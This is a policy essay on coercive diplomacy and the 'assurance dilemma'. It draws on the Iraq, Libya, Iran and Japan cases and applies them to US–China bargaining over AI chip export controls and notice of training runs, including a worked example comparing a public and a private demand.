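Pauly argues that the steps a government takes to make its threat believable often make its promise not to punish a rival that complies less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma. A president who persuades Congress to write sanctions into law makes the threat of sanctions more believable, but may then be unable to lift them on his own. Military or economic strength has a similar effect, since a very strong state can easily carry out its threats and little stops it from doing so after the target has complied.

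The target may expect punishment despite complying for several reasons, and Pauly pairs each with a remedy.

| Why the target expects punishment anyway | What the sender can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same penalty is tied to several demands | Attach a separate penalty to each demand | South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about nuclear weapons |
| Somebody else may impose the penalty | Restrain that actor or keep it out of the talks | Israel might have attacked Iran despite an American deal |
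| Complying would reveal further wrongdoing | Show the target what the sender already knows | British and American officials privately showed Libya evidence of its nuclear programme |

The best evidence for the dilemma comes from Iraq, because American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's private meetings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons and admitted inspectors, partly in the hope of ending economic sanctions. The sanctions and occasional air strikes continued. Saddam eventually told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in 1998 he stopped cooperating. His words are more credible than a public complaint because he had no foreign audience to impress. But Iraq had also hidden much about its past programmes, which gave its opponents a reason to keep up the pressure.

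American governments seem to pay little attention to assurance, at least in public. Pauly counted about thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the average National Security Strategy, the document in which a president sets out foreign policy aims. The count excludes private messages, where assurances may be more common.

### How often coercive diplomacy succeeds

The U.S. Institute of Peace's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, covers eight American attempts after the Cold War. It defines coercive diplomacy as the threat or limited use of military force to change the behaviour of a state or group. According to the institute, Art reported that only 20 per cent of attempts met their policy objective. Twenty per cent of eight is not a whole number, so he must have counted attempts differently, perhaps by dividing long disputes into several.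 He also acknowledged that success is hard to define because governments often change their objectives along the way.

Other counts of how often coercive diplomacy succeeds are similarly low. George and Simons studied seven American attempts between 1941 and 1991 and found two clear successes (Laos in 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis), three clear failures (Japan in 1941, North Vietnam in 1965 and Iraq in 1990–91) and two ambiguous results. Pauly cites studies that put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 per cent, depending on the counting method.

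These figures are evidence against the belief that a powerful state can usually get its way by threatening a weaker one. They don't show that pressure works worse than persuasion, because governments often turn to threats after persuasion has failed. They also provide little evidence about chip controls, which would not count as coercive diplomacy under Art and Cronin's definition because they involve no military force.

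### Libya in 2003

Libya gave up a covert nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Pauly thinks the talks succeeded because the two governments slowly convinced Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, that they would not attack him once he had disarmed.

Washington first reduced its demands on Libya. For years it had wanted Qaddafi's government gone, which left him nothing to gain by conceding. It dropped that aim as Libya moved towards settling the dispute over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. From 1998 the United Nations tied its sanctions to Lockerbie, while American sanctions concerned weapons, so Libya could settle one dispute without settling the other.

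Secrecy kept out people who might have wrecked the deal. The White House didn't tell Israel or John Bolton, a hawkish State Department official, about the talks. In October 2003 the Americans and British intercepted a ship carrying uranium enrichment equipment to Libya. Bolton planned to announce the seizure at a press conference, but the White House stopped him, and intelligence officers told the Libyans privately instead. Libya admitted inspectors within two weeks. Qaddafi's son later said that this discretion had convinced his father that the Americans and British were not looking for an excuse to attack.

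Qaddafi hesitated again in December, when American troops captured Saddam. He told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that he did not want to look as if he had given in to Washington and feared an attack if he admitted having banned weapons. Blair promised that the British and American governments would respond positively. Libya then announced that it was disarming "with its own free will", and Blair publicly praised Qaddafi's courage.

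President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's disarmament. Pauly replies that the talks began before the invasion and that Qaddafi had revealed his most secret equipment before Saddam's capture. But American troops were already gathering near Iraq when Qaddafi's son approached British intelligence, so fear of an attack may have prompted the offer. Sanctions had also badly damaged Libya's economy, and the country was producing about half as much oil as in the 1970s. Some scholars think Libya's scientists were so far from building a bomb that Qaddafi gave up little.

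The case still supports Pauly's argument that a stronger threat is not enough. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Qaddafi took American threats more seriously but bought more nuclear equipment. The effect of handling the ship's seizure privately is harder to judge, because the seizure increased the pressure on Libya while the privacy reassured it.

Later events weakened the Libyan example. Britain promised in 2006 not to use force against Libya, but in 2011 British and American aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. According to Pauly, participants in the American debate about intervening hardly mentioned the 2003 bargain. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American leaders may forget an assurance when another concern becomes urgent.

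### Iran before and after 2018

Iran fits the theory less neatly. In 2003 it scaled back its nuclear weapons work because it feared an American attack, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly acknowledges this but notes that the concession was partial, since Iran moved some of the work underground and continued research it could more easily deny. A severe enough threat can evidently produce some compliance without much assurance.

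The 2015 agreement went further. American and Iranian officials had explored a deal in secret talks in Oman before formal negotiations made progress. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. Pauly points to several changes that made the American assurance more believable. President Barack Obama's administration negotiated only about the nuclear programme, leaving aside Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and separated nuclear sanctions from the rest. It also publicly discouraged Israel from attacking Iran and worked out with Congress how far legislators could interfere with sanctions relief.

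Pauly also observes that Iran began serious talks only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, which is hard to explain if threats alone persuaded it to negotiate. But Iranians had also just elected Hassan Rouhani, a president who wanted a deal, and the agreement offered large economic benefits, so any of these three factors could have been decisive.

In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions in a campaign of "maximum pressure". His administration wanted Iran to accept further nuclear restrictions and to change its missile programme and conduct in the region, but Iran refused. The political scientist Todd Sechser listed this attempt with American pressure on China over trade and on North Korea over nuclear weapons. None of the three had succeeded when he wrote.

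Pauly's theory predicts Iran's refusal, because Washington had just restored penalties it had promised to lift. However, the new demands were also much larger than the old ones, so Iran might have refused them even from a government it trusted. For Beijing, the more relevant point may be that one president can cancel another's agreement. Xi would have to consider this before trading anything permanent for a promise from Trump.

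### Whether export controls can be traded

Export controls are leverage only if Beijing thinks some concession would lift them or prevent new ones. American officials have given several reasons for the controls, including slowing China's military AI and protecting the American lead. No agreement on AI safety would remove all these reasons, much as South Africa could not end the sanctions over apartheid by giving up its nuclear weapons.

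Washington's official position is that the controls are not negotiable, but Trump approved sales of the H200 chip in return for a share of the revenue. Beijing has therefore seen controls loosened for money, though never for a safety commitment. This probably weakens both the threat and the assurance, because a control that Washington has relaxed for money may not last, and one that it calls essential to national security may remain whatever China does about safety.

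Relaxing existing controls would also be hard to defend at home. Washington could avoid this by leaving existing controls out of the bargain and making only a new restriction conditional. Pauly's comparison of different kinds of threat supports this approach, because a promise not to begin a punishment is usually easier to believe than a promise to end one. A conditional restriction would also give China no hardware it doesn't already have.

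This leverage may be weakening as China turns to its own chips. But Chinese companies still rent advanced American chips abroad, and McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. A threat to cut off those rentals would therefore probably matter more than an offer to sell China another chip.

### Pressure, reassurance and threats of sabotage

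McGuire would widen the American lead while holding talks only on safety. He estimates that closing every loophole in the controls could extend the lead from about eight months to 18 to 24 months. China would then be more likely to keep an agreement, for fear that superior American AI would detect cheating. His main argument against loosening the controls is that Washington would have to give up its advantage first and trust China to behave well afterward.

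In this plan, the United States offers China its own restraint, and the controls are supposed to make that restraint more valuable to China. The controls are not a conditional threat, because China cannot end them by complying. For the plan to work, Beijing must believe that a president with a two-year lead would hold American companies back. Bessent gave some support for this in September when he said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, which implies that a safer lead might make a pause possible. But the specialists Qian interviewed couldn't say how large a lead would be enough.

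The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 shows how this kind of pressure can fail. George and Simons describe the embargo as a tacit ultimatum. Japan's military depended on American oil, and Washington was demanding that Japan leave China. Japanese leaders thought that complying would humiliate them and end their hopes of dominating the region, so they went to war with a country they knew to be stronger. Advanced chips are less urgent for an army than fuel, and Washington has not asked China for a comparable concession. Still, cutting off a vital supply does not ensure that the target will seek a settlement.

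Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that Washington should make clear that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule in China. They think Chinese leaders would cut corners on safety, or even start a war, if they believed that American AI threatened the party's rule. They also think China will eventually build very powerful AI whatever the United States does, because it has skilled engineers and Washington can't keep computing power from it indefinitely. They suggest that Washington could also use AI for purposes that benefit everyone, such as repairing security flaws in widely used free software.

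A general reassurance ("I don't intend to harm you") is a broader promise than the assurance in a coercive demand ("I won't carry out this threat if you comply"). A government can give the coercive assurance while openly competing with its rival, so it is easier to combine with export controls. A general reassurance is harder to believe from a government that is restricting chips, though the software repairs would be a visible act and not just a friendly statement. Brundage and Werner don't ask Washington to stop competing, and they accept that the controls have slowed China.

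In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose that each major power make it known that it might sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seemed likely to give that rival control over everyone else. Each power would expect its own attempt at such control to fail, so none would try. Hendrycks and his coauthors compare this to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

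The proposal has an advantage over many coercive demands because it asks each side to refrain from something it has not yet done, and both sides face the same threat. But the assurance is weak unless the two governments agree on which projects are safe from sabotage, because a rival might fear an attack on an ordinary commercial model. The threat could also discourage openness, because a government that reports a large project would be telling its rival what to attack. This is Pauly's problem of a concession that invites further punishment. Washington would therefore find it difficult to threaten sabotage while asking for information about AI projects.

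Some Americans think any binding agreement would be a mistake. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but warns against signing limits that one side could secretly break. Its example is the Soviet Union, which built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. This warning is strongest against limits on training. It is weaker against a duty to give notice, because American companies could honour that duty without falling behind, even if China secretly broke it.

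### One demand in two wordings

Suppose that Washington wants China to give notice of large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. It is prepared to cut off Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centres if China refuses. In the first version, the president makes the demand on television:

> China must notify the United States of every large AI training run, starting on 1 June. If it refuses, we will cut off its access to our chips in foreign data centres. We will never let China win this race.

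In the second version, a senior official delivers a private message:

> Each government would give the other two weeks' notice of any training run above an agreed size. We will begin on 1 March. If we have no arrangement by 1 June, we will cut off your companies' access to our chips in foreign data centres. If your notices are arriving, we will not cut off access, even if we disagree about other things. You may announce the arrangement first, as your own proposal.

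The penalty and the deadline are the same, but the phrases affect China's decision differently.

| Phrase | Credibility of the threat | Assurance | Cost of accepting in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "China must notify the United States" | Higher, because Americans would notice a retreat | Lower, because another demand may follow | Higher, because only China has to obey |
| "We will never let China win this race" | Slightly higher | Much lower, because the penalty seems permanent | Higher, because accepting looks like defeat |
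| "Each government would give the other" | Little change | Higher, because Washington would also lose if the arrangement ended | Lower, because the duty is equal |
| "If we have no arrangement by 1 June", said privately | Lower than in public | Little change | Lower, because the Chinese public hears no threat |
| "Even if we disagree about other things" | Little change | Higher, because disputes over Taiwan or trade would not trigger this penalty | Little change |
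| "You may announce the arrangement first" | No change | Slightly higher, because Washington gives up a chance to boast | Lower, because Xi can present it as his idea |

A simple calculation combines these effects. As before, c is the cost of the penalty, p and q are its probabilities if China refuses or accepts, and d is the domestic cost of accepting. Let b be what the arrangement itself is worth to China. It should accept if

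b + (p − q) × c ≥ d.

Suppose c is 4 in both versions. The public demand is one-sided, so b is −1, and d is 3 because accepting looks like surrender. China puts p at 0.9 but q at 0.5, because it half expects the penalty even if it accepts. The left side is 0.6, which is less than d, so China refuses. In the private version, b is 1 because China also receives notices, and d is 1. China is less sure of the threat and puts p at 0.6, but it also believes the assurance and puts q at 0.2. The left side is now 2.6, which is more than d, so China accepts. The difference between p and q is 0.4 in both versions, so the private message is just as coercive, even though its threat is less credible.

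With these invented numbers, the rival could still agree after a public threat. If the president made the threat on television but offered equal duties and a clear assurance, b would be 1, p 0.9 and q 0.2. The left side would then be 3.8, enough to outweigh domestic political damage of 3. Secrecy alone would not be enough, because a one-sided demand with a weak assurance would still be a bad deal. Washington should therefore write a private message that it could defend if someone leaked it.

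Chinese state media have asked for something like reciprocal terms. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), China's state broadcaster said in a post before the September talks that any rules the United States proposed should apply to American companies first. It also wanted the two sides to distinguish real security threats from technological competition. The think tank points out that Washington already restricts some releases by American companies, so it could meet much of the first condition without a large new concession. The post may have been a bargaining position, but offering equal duties would show whether Beijing meant it.

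The promise in the private message also has to come from someone who can keep it. During the Libyan talks, Qaddafi's representatives asked to meet an official senior enough to speak for the whole British government. Chinese officials who watched Bessent and Lutnick quarrel over chip controls in November would have good reason to ask for the same. A president could promise not to issue a particular rule, but not that Congress would never pass a similar law.

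### Whether soft wording invites delay

A rival may treat a polite, private proposal as a chance to gain time. In Laos in 1961, Kennedy signalled early that he would accept a neutral government instead of a pro-Western one. The Communist governments rejected the American proposal, and their allies in Laos began a new offensive. They became more willing to compromise after Kennedy prepared to send troops. During the Cuban missile crisis the next year, he showed his determination first and discussed concessions later. George and Simons suggest he may have learned this from Laos.

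The Laos case is a good argument against reducing a demand before the target has any reason to respond. It is weaker evidence about the effect of courtesy, because Kennedy had changed what he was asking for as well as how he asked. In the example above, Washington can describe the arrangement as mutual and still insist on receiving notices by 1 June.

A deadline discourages delay, but it carries risks. George and Simons warn that the target may think an ultimatum is a bluff, or may reject it because accepting would be humiliating. It may even attack first, as Japan did in 1941. Keeping the deadline private reduces the humiliation but makes a bluff seem more likely, so the sender needs another way to show it is serious. Washington could show Chinese officials the finished text of the chip rule and tell them when it would take effect. This would be more convincing than repeating the threat,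 because Washington would already have done the work of preparing the rule.

The target may also concede just enough to weaken the pressure. China might send notice of one minor training run on 31 May and ask for more time. George and Simons report that before the Gulf War, American officials similarly worried that Saddam would withdraw from only part of Kuwait. Washington could decide in advance how many notices, and of what kind, would earn a postponement. It could then delay the chip rule by a month for each month of proper reporting, instead of choosing between full punishment and none.

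Reversible steps limit what the sender loses if the rival is only stalling. Washington could send its own notices for three months and stop if China sent none in return. The notices would reveal something about American projects but would not slow them. Washington could also write the chip rule to expire after six months unless renewed. An expiry date would make the promise to lift the penalty more believable, but Chinese companies might wait six months instead of pressing their government to settle. If they did, Washington could renew the rule for a longer period. Starting with a permanent rule would put more pressure on China immediately, but Chinese officials would wonder whether any number of notices would get it lifted.
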